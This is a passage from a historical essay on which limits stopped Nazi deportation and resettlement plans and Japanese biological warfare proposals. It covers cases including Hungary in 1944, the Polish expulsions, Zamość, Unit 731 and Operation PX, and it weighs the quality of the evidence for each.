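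Even if Meisinger did make the proposal, he had no troops or police to carry it out. The Japanese government would have had to decide to do it. The proposal would then be some evidence about Meisinger and the Gestapo, but it would help little in judging which atrocities a lack of means prevented.

### Allies and local governments

Germany's need for other governments affected many more people in Europe. The Holocaust Survivors and Remembrance Project sets the Wannsee figures beside estimates of the dead, which are more approximate than they look:

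| Country | Jews on the Wannsee list | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5,600 | 60 |
| Finland | 2,300 | 7 |
| Bulgaria | 48,000 | 11,384 |
| Italy | 58,000 | 7,680 |

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 but let the Danish government continue until August 1943 and did not try to round up the country's Jews until that October. Warnings of the roundup leaked, and Danes hid their Jewish neighbors and ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500. Most of those captured survived in the Theresienstadt ghetto, partly because Danish officials kept asking about them.

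The 11,384 Jews in the Bulgarian row came from Thrace and Macedonia, Greek and Yugoslav lands that Bulgaria had occupied as Germany's ally, and were not among the 48,000 Jews of Bulgaria itself. Bulgarian police arrested them in March 1943 and handed them over. The government had agreed to deliver 20,000 people, which would have required thousands from Bulgaria itself. After protests from members of parliament and church leaders, it halted the deportations from Bulgaria itself that same month, and nearly all of the 48,000 survived.

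The Italian army refused to hand over Jews in the parts of Greece, Croatia and southern France that it occupied. In Greece, the SS deported some 45,000 Jews from Salonika, in the German zone, between March and August 1943, while those in Athens, in the Italian zone, remained. When Italy surrendered in September, German forces occupied its zones and most of Italy, and deportations began there too. The SS deported Jews from Athens the following spring.

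These deportations are evidence that the Italian army had been the obstacle, but gaining control of a place did not always enable the Germans to deport its Jews. Alois Brunner, one of Eichmann's officers, arrived in Nice with a small squad within days of the Italian surrender. Perhaps 25,000 Jews were living in the area, and in about three months he caught fewer than 2,000 people. He had the German army's protection and intended to find the rest, but the French police, who knew the neighborhoods, gave him little help.

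### Hungary in 1944

Hungary comes closest to a test of what happened when that help became available. It was a German ally and had the largest Jewish population still alive in Europe outside the Soviet Union. Its ruler, Miklós Horthy, had passed harsh anti-Jewish laws. In 1941 his officials had expelled some 18,000 Jews they classed as foreigners to occupied Ukraine, where the SS shot most of them. But in 1943 he refused Hitler's demands to deport the rest. On 19 March 1944, German troops occupied the country, mainly to stop it from leaving the war. Horthy stayed in office and appointed a government that would cooperate.

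Eichmann brought almost his entire office to Budapest, according to the Holocaust Historical Society's *Eichmann in Hungary*, but the staff was still small. USHMM's *Deportation of Hungarian Jews* describes how the Hungarian gendarmerie, the rural police, did most of the work of taking Jews from their homes and putting them on trains. The journalist Adam LeBor argues that the deportations could not have happened without Horthy's passivity and the eager help of many thousands of Hungarian officials.

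Mass deportation began in mid-May. Holocaust Rescue's *Introduction to Rescue in Hungary* reports that 148 trains had carried away 437,402 people by 8 July, nearly 8,000 a day. Most went to Auschwitz. The Jewish Foundation for the Righteous estimates that the SS killed about 320,000 of them on arrival and sent about 110,000 to forced labor. Holocaust Rescue says that the SS gassed more than 90 percent at once, but that share is too high if about 110,000 became laborers.

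On 6 or 7 July, Horthy ordered the deportations to stop. Germany was losing the war, foreign governments were protesting and, as USHMM notes, Allied leaders had threatened war crimes trials. By then, Budapest had the only Jewish community left in the country. Eichmann had planned to deport its roughly 230,000 Jews by the end of the month. German troops were still in Hungary, and on 19 July he got about 1,200 prisoners out of a camp near the city against Horthy's order. But without the gendarmes, he could not round up and deport the Jews of Budapest.

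In October the Germans helped the Arrow Cross, a Hungarian fascist party, overthrow Horthy. The new government's men forced tens of thousands of Budapest's Jews to walk toward Austria and shot thousands in the city before the Soviet army took it. In total, nearly 570,000 of the more than 800,000 Jews in wartime Hungary were murdered, according to Zachor Foundation's *Beginning of Mass Deportations of Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz-Birkenau*.

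The deportations started when the Hungarian state began to cooperate, stopped when it withdrew, and resumed in another form when a new government helped, all within about eight months. Eichmann's aim did not change. This very strongly supports premise 1 and the claim that the means had been missing before. Eichmann was limited mostly by whether an administration that could find and guard people would cooperate. A ruler who could find and guard them without another country's police would not have had to stop when Horthy changed his mind.

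But the test is limited, partly because the occupation in March 1944 both brought German power into Hungary and put enthusiastic Hungarian antisemites in charge of the relevant ministries. We can't tell how far Eichmann would have got with German power alone, although Brunner's failure in Nice suggests not nearly as far.

The deportations from Hungary used 148 trains in eight weeks. That is fewer than three a day, a small load for a national railway, so Germany's readiness to run them during a military crisis is weaker evidence than people often think that it put murder ahead of the war. Germany also wanted workers, and the SS set aside about a quarter of the people sent to Auschwitz for labor. Most of the others were still murdered, but the demand for workers makes Hungary a less clear case of killing regardless of the harm to the war effort.

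By 1944 the SS had been murdering Jews for three years, and it had working gas chambers and officers who had organized deportations from a dozen countries. Hungary therefore shows that a regime already carrying out a program will extend it when it gets the chance. It is much weaker evidence that a regime will begin a program that exists only on paper. Jews were also the group that the SS was most determined to kill, so we cannot infer from Eichmann's haste in Hungary that Himmler would have pursued the removal of 31 million Slavs with the same determination.

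## Why Japan did not launch its last biological attacks

In Hungary the SS extended its killing as soon as it had local help. Japanese army commanders, by contrast, turned down several proposals to use biological weapons against Americans, although the army had spent a decade developing them and had spread disease in Chinese cities. A plan rejected in this way does not support premise 2, because the planners did not stop for lack of means. It is hard to tell whether a decision, a shortage or the surrender stopped a plan, since Japan's planners faced all three between March 1944 and August 1945.

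### Unit 731 and its attacks in China

In 1932 Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, persuaded his superiors to set up a laboratory in Tokyo for biological weapons. The next year his staff began experimenting on people in Manchuria, the region of northeastern China that Japan had just occupied. The army turned this group into Unit 731 in 1936, with Emperor Hirohito's approval, and officially called it an epidemic prevention and water supply department. The historian Keiichi Tsuneishi, in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005), writes that Ishii's network of units had a staff of 10,045 by the end of 1939. From two lists of specimens, he counts 850 people who had died in its experiments by July 1943. Specialists widely accept a total of about 3,000 deaths by the end of the war.

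The network also attacked Chinese cities from the air. On 27 October 1940 it spread plague in Ningbo, where two local researchers later identified 106 dead by name. Tsuneishi regards even this attack as a military failure, because the army had risked heavy bombers on a low flight. In February 1941 Ishii admitted to a superior that starting an epidemic on purpose was harder than he had thought.

The army tried again on a larger scale during its Zhejiang campaign of 1942, and its own troops moved into the contaminated area. A Japanese medic whom American forces captured in 1944 said that more than 10,000 of them fell ill and more than 1,700 died. He had seen the statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing and believed the real toll was higher.

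In 2002 a Tokyo court found that Japanese troops had spread plague, typhoid and other diseases in Quzhou, Ningbo and Changde, but it refused the victims compensation. Estimates of Chinese deaths from Japanese germ warfare differ enormously. The Christian Science Monitor's *Belatedly, Japan admits use of germ warfare* puts the dead in the thousands, while Rabbi Abraham Cooper, in *Tokyo Must Address the Actions of Its Wartime 'Killing Machine'*, writes that the toll may have reached 200,000. The highest totals probably include later epidemics, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary wartime disease.

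### A team for Saipan

The best-documented Pacific island proposal of 1944 concerned Saipan, which American forces invaded that June. In his last lecture, *731部隊？なぜ今？* ("Unit 731? Why Now?", 2024), Tsuneishi describes a Unit 731 roster that archivists had recently opened. It records that on 25 March 1944 the unit assigned men to the general staff for a "special epidemic prevention survey" in the Saipan area, from which they never returned.

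The roster does not mention an attack. But in the early 1980s, a former pharmacist officer and a former warrant officer separately told Tsuneishi about farewell parties for members of the team, and they gave two of the names that he found on the roster more than 30 years later. This is unusually good support for old memories, although the evidence that the team was meant to attack still comes from veterans.

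Nobody seems to have refused to carry out this plan. The army sent the team, but it failed. The plan is evidence that the general staff was willing to use disease against Americans in the spring of 1944, though it was not an atrocity plan in the sense used here, because its targets would have been soldiers.

### Balloons without germs

By 1944 the Japanese army's only weapon that could reach the American mainland was a paper balloon carried across the Pacific by the wind. Akira Yamada's *風船爆弾作戦と本土決戦準備* ("The Balloon Bomb Operation and Preparations for the Decisive Battle on the Mainland", 2024) traces the project to a request from the general staff's operations section on 15 August 1942. The section asked for "decisive weapons", a larger Unit 731 and, for the more distant future, weapons to exterminate hostile peoples.

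Tsuneishi writes that the general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons after the disaster of 1942. But the operations section made its request during the Zhejiang campaign, and the army was still developing germ weapons for the balloons in 1944, so the loss of confidence was either late or incomplete.

The planners first intended the balloons to carry plague. When this proved impractical, they chose a cattle disease that would damage America's food supply, and a field test succeeded in May 1944. Noboru Kuba, a technical officer on the project, later described a meeting where staff officers and scientists agreed the weapon was fit for use. One staff officer then went to consult General Hideki Tojo and returned with a refusal. Tojo feared that if Japan destroyed America's cattle, the Americans would burn Japan's rice at harvest time.

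Kuba wrote this account in 1990, and part of it is wrong. He dated the refusal to September 1944, but General Yoshijiro Umezu had replaced Tojo as army chief of staff in July. A meeting between May and July would fit better.

Documents from 1944 indirectly support Kuba's account of the motive. In July, army headquarters judged that the United States might use poison gas and ordered Japanese troops in China to stop using it, so as not to give the Americans an excuse. General Shunroku Hata, who commanded the army in China, grumbled about the order in his diary. Yamada infers that headquarters gave up the idea of putting germs on the balloons for the same reason.

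On 25 October 1944 Umezu ordered the balloon attack to begin. His order lists explosive and incendiary bombs but no germs. By April 1945 the army had launched about 9,300 balloons, of which perhaps 1,000 reached North America. They killed six people in Oregon.

This is the clearest case of a state choosing not to carry out a plan. The army had a way of reaching America, which it used thousands of times, and its experts believed they had a disease ready to send. We don't know whether the disease would have spread, but the army didn't leave it out for lack of means.

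### Operation PX and Cherry Blossoms at Night

In December 1944 the Naval General Staff, with Vice Admiral Jisaburo Ozawa leading the proposal, began planning Operation PX with Ishii's help. Submarines would carry aircraft across the Pacific to spread plague and other diseases in San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The planners finished the plan on 26 March 1945, and Umezu rejected it soon afterward. The navy probably could not proceed without him because the germs and the specialists belonged to the army.

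Umezu reportedly said that germ warfare would grow into "an endless battle of humanity against bacteria" and that the world would hold Japan in contempt. SOFREP's *The Terrifying Cherry Blossoms at Night of the Japanese Military*, a popular account, quotes this explanation but claims that he refused mainly because Japan lacked the five large submarines the plan required.

The navy really was short of these submarines, the I-400 class. Yamada mentions delays in building them, and only two were in service by March 1945. But each could carry three aircraft, enough for a smaller attack. In July the navy sent both against the American fleet anchorage at Ulithi, and the war ended before they could strike. So Umezu's refusal stopped an attack that the navy could still have tried in some form.

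The accounts of Operation PX and Cherry Blossoms at Night come from different witnesses and end differently, though SOFREP, like many popular accounts, treats them as the same plan. Yoshio Eno, a former navy captain who had helped plan Operation PX, first spoke about it publicly in a 1977 newspaper interview. Mizobuchi, who had trained recruits for Unit 731, described Cherry Blossoms at Night to Cooper in the late 1990s. He said that in July 1945 he had helped train suicide pilots to attack San Diego from five submarines, and that Japan's surrender stopped the attack. Cooper does not report who proposed or approved it, or whether anyone objected.

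If Mizobuchi was right about the date, people in Unit 731 were preparing an attack on California about three months after Umezu rejected one. They may have been acting without permission, or someone may have revived the plan. Either way, Umezu's refusal would have been less final than it looks. But Mizobuchi may have confused his own training work with a plan he had only heard about. The navy's two I-400 submarines left for Ulithi that month, which makes an imminent attack on San Diego less likely.

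### Ishii's last proposal

After Japan surrendered on 15 August 1945, Ishii apparently wanted to attack the American troops coming to occupy the country. Kyodo News' *731部隊計劃在戰爭結束後對美軍進行細菌戰* (2006) ("Unit 731 Planned Germ Warfare Against U.S. Forces After the End of the War") describes Ishii's notes from that month, which mention spreading weapons around the country and using sailing ships to move men and equipment. In an entry for 26 August, two days before the first Americans arrived, Ishii recorded instructions from Umezu and his deputy, Torashiro Kawabe, not to die in vain and to wait calmly for the next opportunity.

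Ishii still had trained people, but he had to get them and their equipment to Japan. The War Ministry had already ordered Unit 731 to destroy the evidence of its work. An attack would also have broken the surrender that Umezu had to carry out. The instructions contain no objection to germ warfare, and "the next opportunity" suggests the opposite. But Umezu and Kawabe were trying to restrain an officer who seemed ready for a suicide attack, so they may have chosen words he would accept.

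### How good the evidence is

| Proposal | What ended it | Documents from the time | Later recollections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saipan, 1944 | The team never returned | Unit roster | Veterans, early 1980s and late 1990s |
| Germs on balloons, 1944 | Fear of retaliation, probably | Umezu's order for ordinary bombs; Hata's diary, about gas only | Kuba, 1990 |
| Operation PX, 1945 | Umezu's refusal | None in the usual accounts | Eno, 1977 |
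| Cherry Blossoms at Night, 1945 | Surrender | None in the usual accounts | Mizobuchi, late 1990s |
| Attack on occupation troops, 1945 | Orders from Umezu and Kawabe | Ishii's notes | None needed |

The evidence for Umezu's most famous refusal is therefore weaker than the evidence for the change in the balloons' load. Umezu died in 1949, and Eno did not speak publicly until 1977. The words attributed to Umezu may be accurate, but someone could also have altered them to make the army's leaders look better.

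Postwar interrogations add little evidence. American investigators promised Ishii's men immunity in exchange for their research data. In January 1946 Japan's chief of intelligence told Masaji Kitano, a former commander of Unit 731, not to talk about human experiments or germ attacks. Tsuneishi, who heard this from Kitano, notes that the first two American reports mention neither. The Americans learned more only after the Soviet Union announced that it wanted to try the people responsible. A witness's silence about Operation PX in 1946 is therefore poor evidence that nobody had planned it.

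Sources from before the surrender avoid some of these problems. The National Archives' guide to American records, *Select Documents*, notes that US intelligence knew between 1941 and 1943 of Japanese attacks that had caused local outbreaks of plague or cholera. *Unlocked Japan's wartime chamber of horrors* reports that the US National Archives gave Japanese historians access to 17,000 frames of microfilmed records. More may follow, since WBHM's *New details emerge about Japan's notorious WWII germ warfare program* reports that documents released in 2025 have helped researchers.

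### Restraint or calculation

These cases suggest that leaders of a brutal regime sometimes choose not to use weapons they have. One objection is that Japan's commanders held back only because the attacks would not have helped them. They had seen an expensive air raid on Ningbo kill about a hundred people and a later attack kill their own soldiers. A few aircraft over San Diego could not have saved Japan in 1945, and germ attacks after the surrender would have achieved even less.

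This reply may be enough to explain Umezu's decisions in 1945, but it explains the balloons less well. According to Kuba, the officers at the meeting expected the cattle disease to work. The army then sent thousands of balloons with ordinary bombs, though Yamada judges that they lacked the power and accuracy to do much damage. The general staff was evidently willing to make attacks of little military use, but disease would have added the risk that the Americans would retaliate against Japan's food supply.

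Japan's choice of victims also fits a fear of retaliation. The army used germs and gas against China, which could not respond with the same weapons, and it stopped using gas there when it thought the United States might. Saipan is an exception. The team left for the island while Tojo was chief of staff, after President Roosevelt had twice warned Japan about its chemical attacks in China. Tojo may have thought that attacking soldiers was less risky than attacking America's food. The fall of Saipan, which brought Japan within range of American bombers, may also have made retaliation seem more likely.

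The reply that the attacks "would not have helped" is mostly right if it takes retaliation into account. There is little sign that the commanders had moral objections. Umezu's reported reasons were Japan's reputation and the risk of an uncontrollable epidemic, not the lives of people in California. China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead* calls him a chief supporter of Ishii. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious point of view, but Umezu did command the army in Manchuria from 1939 to 1944, which made him Unit 731's superior throughout its attacks on Chinese cities.

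Still, calculation was enough to keep germs off the balloons. Tojo feared that the Americans would retaliate by burning Japan's rice, and they could have done so however many balloons Japan had or however good the disease was. Someone who knew in June 1944 about the general staff's 1942 request, the balloons and the successful test would probably have predicted a biological attack on America, and would have been wrong because they left out Tojo's fear. States have kept other terrible weapons ready for decades without using them, so knowing that a state has the means and a plan is not enough to predict an attack.

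## Whether defeat, manpower or labor needs stopped the plans

German plans usually slowed down amid shortages, quarrels and lost battles, and few ended with one commander's refusal, as Operation PX did with Umezu's. Officials often blamed an obstacle that another office had caused. To find which obstacle held a plan back, we can look for a time or place where one obstacle was absent and see whether the plan went further. Hungary in 1944 is one such case, because the deportations started when the gendarmes helped and stopped when that help ended.

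Comparing cases rarely isolates the effect of one obstacle. Obstacles tend to occur together, since a losing army takes men, trains and food away from the plan. And when one obstacle disappears, another may still stop the plan.

### Expulsions while Germany was winning

Germany was winning the war from September 1939 to the summer of 1941, so defeat can't explain what happened in those years to the expulsions from annexed western Poland. Łuczak (1969), in *Expulsions of Polish Civilians in the Territories Incorporated into the Reich 1939–1945*, writes that the police at first meant to remove about 7 million people, even more than the 4.4 million in the early SS plan. On 8 November 1939 SS commanders met in Kraków and set a nearer goal of 1 million Poles and Jews by the end of February 1940. They came nowhere near it. Heydrich divided the work into a series of shorter plans, with these results:

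| Period | Target | People moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 December 1939 | 80,000 | Over 80,000 |
| February–March 1940 | 40,000 | About 40,000 |
| May 1940–January 1941 | About 120,000 | About 133,000 |
| January–March 1941 | 250,000 by May | 25,000 |

The first three rows cover only the Wartheland, the largest annexed province, while the last covers all the annexed provinces. The SS met its smaller targets only because the planners kept cutting larger ones. In December 1939 Heydrich's office wanted to expel 600,000 Jews by the end of April, and in January 1941 to move about 830,000 people within the year.

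According to German records, 365,000 people were taken from the annexed provinces to the General Government between December 1939 and early March 1941. Łuczak considers the records incomplete and estimates about 600,000 for the whole war. These figures are 5 to 14 percent of the number planned, depending on which count and which target we use.

Even the small operations gave the SS trouble. Albert Rapp, who organized the expulsions from Poznań, reported in December 1939 that poor communications were the main hindrance, because he often could not reach some districts by telephone. In the towns, police went to the addresses on their lists and found that people had fled. In the countryside, they had to bring families 30 or 40 kilometers to a camp or station. Some of the people they expelled walked home. Himmler ordered the police to shoot anyone who came back, but *Absolute Organizational Deficiency*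 (Rutherford 2003), a study of the December operation, found no evidence that they shot many.

The commanders in Kraków had ruled out moving people by road because they had too few guards, so they depended on trains, which needed Polish workers to run. In early 1940 the railway in the General Government employed 36,640 Poles and only 9,298 Germans, and Polish railwaymen had already refused coal and water to one expulsion train. Rutherford writes that the railway and the army also sometimes took trains meant for the expulsions. German officials asked the SS to exempt Poles who worked for them, and Łuczak names the need for labor as one reason the planners lowered their targets.

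Germany also needed somewhere to send the people it expelled. Hans Frank, who governed the General Government, complained that it was overcrowded and short of food. Göring supported him and in March 1940 forbade further deportations of Jews there without Frank's consent. On 15 March 1941, the RSHA stopped the expulsion trains until further notice because the army needed the railways to prepare its attack on the Soviet Union and needed housing for the soldiers it was moving into Frank's territory.

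The SS's actions after the halt help to separate these obstacles. Between May 1941 and October 1944 it evicted another 194,428 people in the Wartheland and resettled them inside the province, usually in worse housing or on smaller farms. Heinemann and colleagues estimate that Germany also took about 1.7 million people from occupied Poland to the Reich as forced laborers. So the police could still clear villages, and the railways could carry Poles in very large numbers when somebody at the destination wanted them. In March 1941 the SS lacked a place to send people whom no German official wanted.

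Germany conquered an enormous territory farther east that summer, which gave it a possible destination, but the SS still did not resume the expulsions on their old scale. Trains were probably the next limit, because the army was using the lines to the front. The test therefore rules out defeat as the cause of the halt in 1941 and makes a shortage of police unlikely, but it can't fully separate the effect of lacking trains from the effect of lacking a destination.

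### Nisko and Madagascar

The SS had tried to create such a destination before. *The Origins of the Final Solution* (Browning 2004) describes how Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, told Eichmann on 6 October 1939 to arrange the expulsion of 70,000 to 80,000 Jews from the area around Katowice, because he wanted to gain experience for larger operations. Eichmann, an ambitious official whose work on Jewish emigration was declining, quickly turned this into a plan to expel all Jews from Vienna in about nine months.

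He chose a site near Nisko, a town on the San River in occupied Poland. Between 18 and 27 October, five trains left for Nisko with 4,760 people. The guards kept the best workers from the first train to build barracks in a swampy meadow. They marched the rest east and told them never to return. Guards treated later arrivals similarly.

Müller ordered a stop to the Nisko deportations on 20 October, explaining that deportations required central coordination. Eichmann saved a few trains from cancellation. He added 400 men from the Czech town of Mährisch Ostrau to one of them after his deputy, Rolf Günther, suggested it to protect the prestige of the police there. A broken bridge over the San held up a last transport of 323 people from Prague, but Berlin had already ended the scheme by then. The most likely reason is that Himmler gave priority to another expulsion, which would provide homes for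 Germans arriving from the Baltic states. On 11 October he had ordered the Polish port of Gdynia cleared for them, and deporting Jews from Vienna would not have freed any homes there.

The Madagascar plan, by contrast, failed because Britain controlled the sea, and no railway or police force on the Continent could make up for that. In June 1940, with France collapsing, Franz Rademacher of the Foreign Ministry proposed sending Europe's Jews to the French island off the coast of Africa. By August, Eichmann's office had a plan to ship 4 million people there in four years, using 120 ships. This was a million people a year, the same pace that the RSHA later set for removing 31 million people from the East. Britain neither surrendered nor made peace that autumn, so the plan could not go ahead.

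The British navy protected the people on Eichmann's list only from deportation to Madagascar. Browning argues that the Germans learned from these years that murdering people was often easier than resettling them. The limit that held back an expulsion reduced how many people the Germans could expel, but it did not keep those people alive.

### Zamość

On 12 November 1942 Himmler declared the Zamość area the first German settlement area in the General Government. The expulsions began on the night of 27 November, days after the Soviet army had surrounded the Germans at Stalingrad. They paused in March 1943, resumed in June and ended in August.

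Heinemann estimates that about 50,000 people were expelled and about 8,000 died. Other historians often say about 110,000 were expelled from nearly 300 villages, but that figure probably includes many who fled before the police arrived. Heinemann and colleagues count 13,000 German settlers. There were fewer settlers than people expelled partly by design, because the SS combined small Polish farms into larger German ones, but the gap also fits the general shortage of settlers.

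Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in Lublin, could not keep the operation secret once it had reached the first villages. Peasants fled with their animals, and many joined or fed the partisans, who attacked the police and burned settlers' farms. The settlers had to bring in crops on unfamiliar land while fearing they would be killed at night. Peasants in neighboring districts expected to be next and had little reason to sow or deliver grain.

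This caused a bitter quarrel, since Frank's civil administration had to deliver food to Germany. Ernst Zörner, the governor of the Lublin district, protested that the expulsions were ruining the harvest and strengthening the resistance. He lost his post in the spring of 1943, but Frank took the complaint to Hitler in May. Frank objected on practical grounds and did not oppose Germanizing the land after the war. Himmler went ahead with the summer operation anyway and used it partly as a sweep against the partisans, so the civil administration's opposition was not enough by itself to stop the expulsions.

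From the same district, Globocnik also ran Operation Reinhard, in which the SS murdered about 1.7 million Jews between March 1942 and late 1943, mostly at the camps of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. He had few German staff for this too, but German officials had already registered the Jews, confined most of them in ghettos and taken away their food and property. Jews who escaped risked denunciation and had far fewer places to hide than Polish peasants, who lived in open villages, knew the forests and could find neighbors to take them in.

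The need for labor protected a group only when the regime's leaders cared more about the group's work than about getting rid of its members. Germany needed the harvest from Polish peasants, which gave Frank an argument against expelling them. It also needed Jewish workers, and army commanders asked to keep them in arms production, but the SS murdered most of them anyway. In November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced laborers around Lublin in two days. The 1941 decision to use Soviet prisoners for labor had a similarly uneven effect.

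Zamość comes closer than any other case to showing that a shortage of police stopped a plan. With enough men to surround every village at once, Globocnik would have caught more people. But he made the attempt during the war, and we can't tell how many more men he would have had after a German victory, or how long the partisans would have fought without hope of a Soviet advance.

### The halt of 1943

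On 12 January 1943 Himmler told Meyer to make the settlement plan much bigger by adding Lithuania, Belarus and Crimea, among other areas. The next day Hitler signed a decree to free men and women for the war effort, in which he also ordered government offices to stop planning for peacetime, including work of this kind. The last German troops at Stalingrad surrendered on 2 February.

Meyer's staff kept working for some months, and the office formally stopped work in the second half of the year. By 1944 Meyer was at a training school of the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS. The colonies ended as the front moved west. In November 1943 the SS evacuated Hegewald, a settlement of about 10,000 ethnic Germans near Zhytomyr, before the Soviet army arrived. By the end of 1944, according to Heinemann and colleagues, the SS had moved 250,000 ethnic Germans out of the Soviet Union and into the Wartheland.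 It had been gathering these people to settle the East.

The dates are good evidence that the war ended the planning, but much weaker evidence that it ended the expulsions, because the mass transports from the annexed provinces had stopped two years earlier, when Germany was winning. The SS also kept murdering Jews after Stalingrad and extended the killing to Hungary a year later.

### Trains, police and places to send people

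A rough calculation shows which of these limits would have mattered in a long program. The RSHA draft called for removing 31 million people in 30 years, or about 1.03 million a year. In Hungary the SS and the gendarmes deported 437,000 people in eight weeks. At that rate, they would have deported about 2.8 million in a year, nearly three times the yearly number in the plan.

The Hungarian trains carried almost 3,000 people each. With trains that full, the RSHA would have needed about 350 trains a year, or one a day. At 1,000 people per train, as in December 1939, it would have needed three a day. The German railways could have managed either number in peacetime, so a shortage of trains probably would not have stopped the plan after a victory.

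But the pace the deporters reached for a few weeks is a poor guide to what they could have kept up for decades. In December 1939 the SS moved 80,000 people in 17 days, a rate of 1.7 million a year, yet it averaged under 300,000 a year over the 15 months to March 1941. The Hungarian figure also leaves out the preparation. The gendarmes began forcing Jews into ghettos in mid-April, a month before the mass deportations, and counting those four weeks lowers the yearly rate to 1.9 million.

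At Zamość, even the higher estimate of 110,000 people in nine months comes to fewer than 150,000 a year. To reach the RSHA's rate, the SS would have needed seven such operations at once, without a pause, for 30 years. Deportations were faster in Hungary mostly because of the police and their local helpers. Hungarian gendarmes knew the villages and worked for a government that most people obeyed, while the police around Zamość faced a population with strong reasons to hide its neighbors.

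The deportees from Hungary also needed almost no place to live, because the SS murdered most of them within hours of their arrival. Expelling 31 million people would have required land, food and shelter for the survivors, or it would have become a mass killing. The postwar expulsion of Germans shows how much a destination matters. In 1946 Poland and Czechoslovakia, both badly damaged by the war, expelled more than 3 million Germans, about three times the RSHA's yearly rate. The Allies had agreed at Potsdam that occupied Germany would take them in. The Germans had also just lost the war and could hardly resist.

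### Whether victory would have been enough

Many historians hold that only defeat saved the people of Eastern Europe. Łuczak writes that the Allied armies ended the long-term plans. Heinemann and colleagues argue that Nazi leaders answered each failure with more monstrous plans and more brutal methods, and that only Germany's total defeat stopped this. Heinemann rejects the postwar defense that Generalplan Ost was an unrealistic utopia. A German victory would have returned millions of soldiers from the front, freed the railways and given the SS decades to work. It would also have ended the partisans' hope of rescue.

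However, the plans were arguably too large for the regime to carry out even in victory. Heinemann and colleagues themselves blame the repeated failures of resettlement on scarce resources, rivalry between offices, unrealistic aims and limited ability. By March 1942 the SS had brought 511,000 ethnic Germans from Eastern Europe, but 131,000 of them were still in transit camps. Germany had not yet lost the war, and these were the people the regime was trying to help. More conquests would have given the Germans more villages to police, and they would still have needed local people to run the trains and bring in the harvest.

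The second argument is convincing about settlement, since victory would not have ended the shortage of settlers, but much less convincing about expulsion and killing. Evidence from 1939 to 1941 does not resolve whether it holds for them, because Germany was winning but had not yet won. Its army was still preparing for the next campaign and had priority for trains and men.

I doubt a victorious Germany would have removed 31 million people on schedule, but it could probably have removed or killed many millions more than it did.

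 Defeat prevented that, but the earlier shortages and quarrels mattered too, because they delayed the plans until defeat came.

The table lists each plan with the limit that most likely stopped it. The ratings measure the strength of the evidence for that limit, which may be weak even when the plan itself is well documented. The table omits the supposed deportation of Soviet Jews in 1953 because nobody has shown that such a plan existed.

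| Plan | Most likely binding limit | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsions from annexed Poland, 1939–41 | No destination, then no trains | Evictions inside the Wartheland continued after the halt | Fairly strong |
| Nisko, 1939 | Himmler's other priorities | Müller stopped the scheme while trains were running | Strong for the order, moderate for the motive |
| Madagascar, 1940 | British control of the sea | The plan lapsed when Britain fought on | Moderate |
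| Zamość, 1942–43 | Too few police for a population that could flee | Globocnik murdered the Jews of the same district | Moderate |
| Generalplan Ost, settlement | Too few settlers | The planners' own figures | Strong |
| Generalplan Ost, removal of 31 million | Defeat | Planning stopped in 1943, but Germany never had a chance to try in peacetime | Weak to moderate |
| Hunger Plan in occupied cities | Too few troops, and commanders' choices | The army left Kyiv and Kharkiv unsealed | Moderate |
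| Deportation of Hungary's Jews | Hungarian cooperation | Deportations started and stopped with it | Strong |
| Operation PX, 1945 | Umezu's refusal | Later recollections | Weak |

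## Whether a draft shows what a regime would do

The obstacle that stopped a plan matters only if the regime would otherwise have carried out the plan. Nobody can check this directly for most of the German plans, because Germany lost the war first. The argument therefore depends heavily on the drafts, and historians of Nazi Germany have long disagreed about how much they can infer from such documents.

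### Intention and function

*Functionalists vs. Intentionalists* (Bessel, 2003) traces the names of the two camps to a conference at Cumberland Lodge, England, in May 1979, where the historian Tim Mason used them for a quarrel that had already gone on for years. Intentionalists explained the Nazi state's actions mainly by the ideology and stated aims of its leaders, above all Hitler. Functionalists looked at how the regime made decisions and at the pressure its rival offices put on one another.

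For an intentionalist, a draft that matches what Hitler had long said is good evidence of what he would do. Jaeckel (1981) finds that Hitler's recorded remarks of early 1945 contain the same foreign policy he had set out more than 20 years before, though Jaeckel warns that the notes may not be word for word. If Hitler's aims were that stable, a plan that served them was likely to become policy once he had the means.

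Functionalists doubt that anyone was following a master plan. Hans Mommsen called the process "cumulative radicalisation". *The concept of “cumulative radicalisation”* (Kershaw, 1995) explains this as forces within the regime constantly pushing each other into more extreme measures. On this view, a draft may be mainly one office's way of competing with others.

The two camps also disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. In *Hitler and the Genesis of the 'Final Solution'* (1985, translated from a 1977 essay), the functionalist Martin Broszat argued that the murder of the Jews grew out of local killings after the deportations had stalled. Browning's *A Reply to Martin Broszat Regarding the Origins of the Final Solution* notes that Broszat could accept the lack of a signed order, since Hitler would have given it orally, but was troubled that nobody referred to such an order in postwar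 interrogations. Browning thought that Hitler had set the program in motion in the summer of 1941.

Some of the anger in this dispute was moral. Karl Dietrich Bracher charged that historians who avoided the question of guilt made Nazism look almost normal, while Mason complained that his opponents condemned the regime without explaining it. Bessel writes that most serious historians are now to some extent both intentionalists and functionalists. Archives that opened in Eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse helped reconcile the two views by giving historians evidence of both local initiative and Hitler's responsibility.

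The functionalist view makes any single draft weaker evidence of what the leader wanted. It still gives no reassurance about unrealized plans, because offices that keep trying to outdo each other may go further than anything they have written down.

### Drafts that cost their authors little

Hitler left his officials to guess much of what he wanted. *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) reports that Hitler wrote only one major policy document himself in 12 years in power, a 1936 memorandum on preparing the economy for war. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, his link to the ministries, begged to see him, having been unable to report in detail for almost seven weeks. A former adjutant recalled that Hitler had given him important decisions without asking to see the files.

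Kershaw takes his title from a February 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the food ministry, where Backe later worked on the Hunger Plan. Willikens told his audience not to wait for orders. He said everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish", and that those who did it well might one day see their work suddenly become law. Kershaw argues that radical proposals in line with Hitler's known aims were almost certain to be approved unless they were badly timed or counterproductive.

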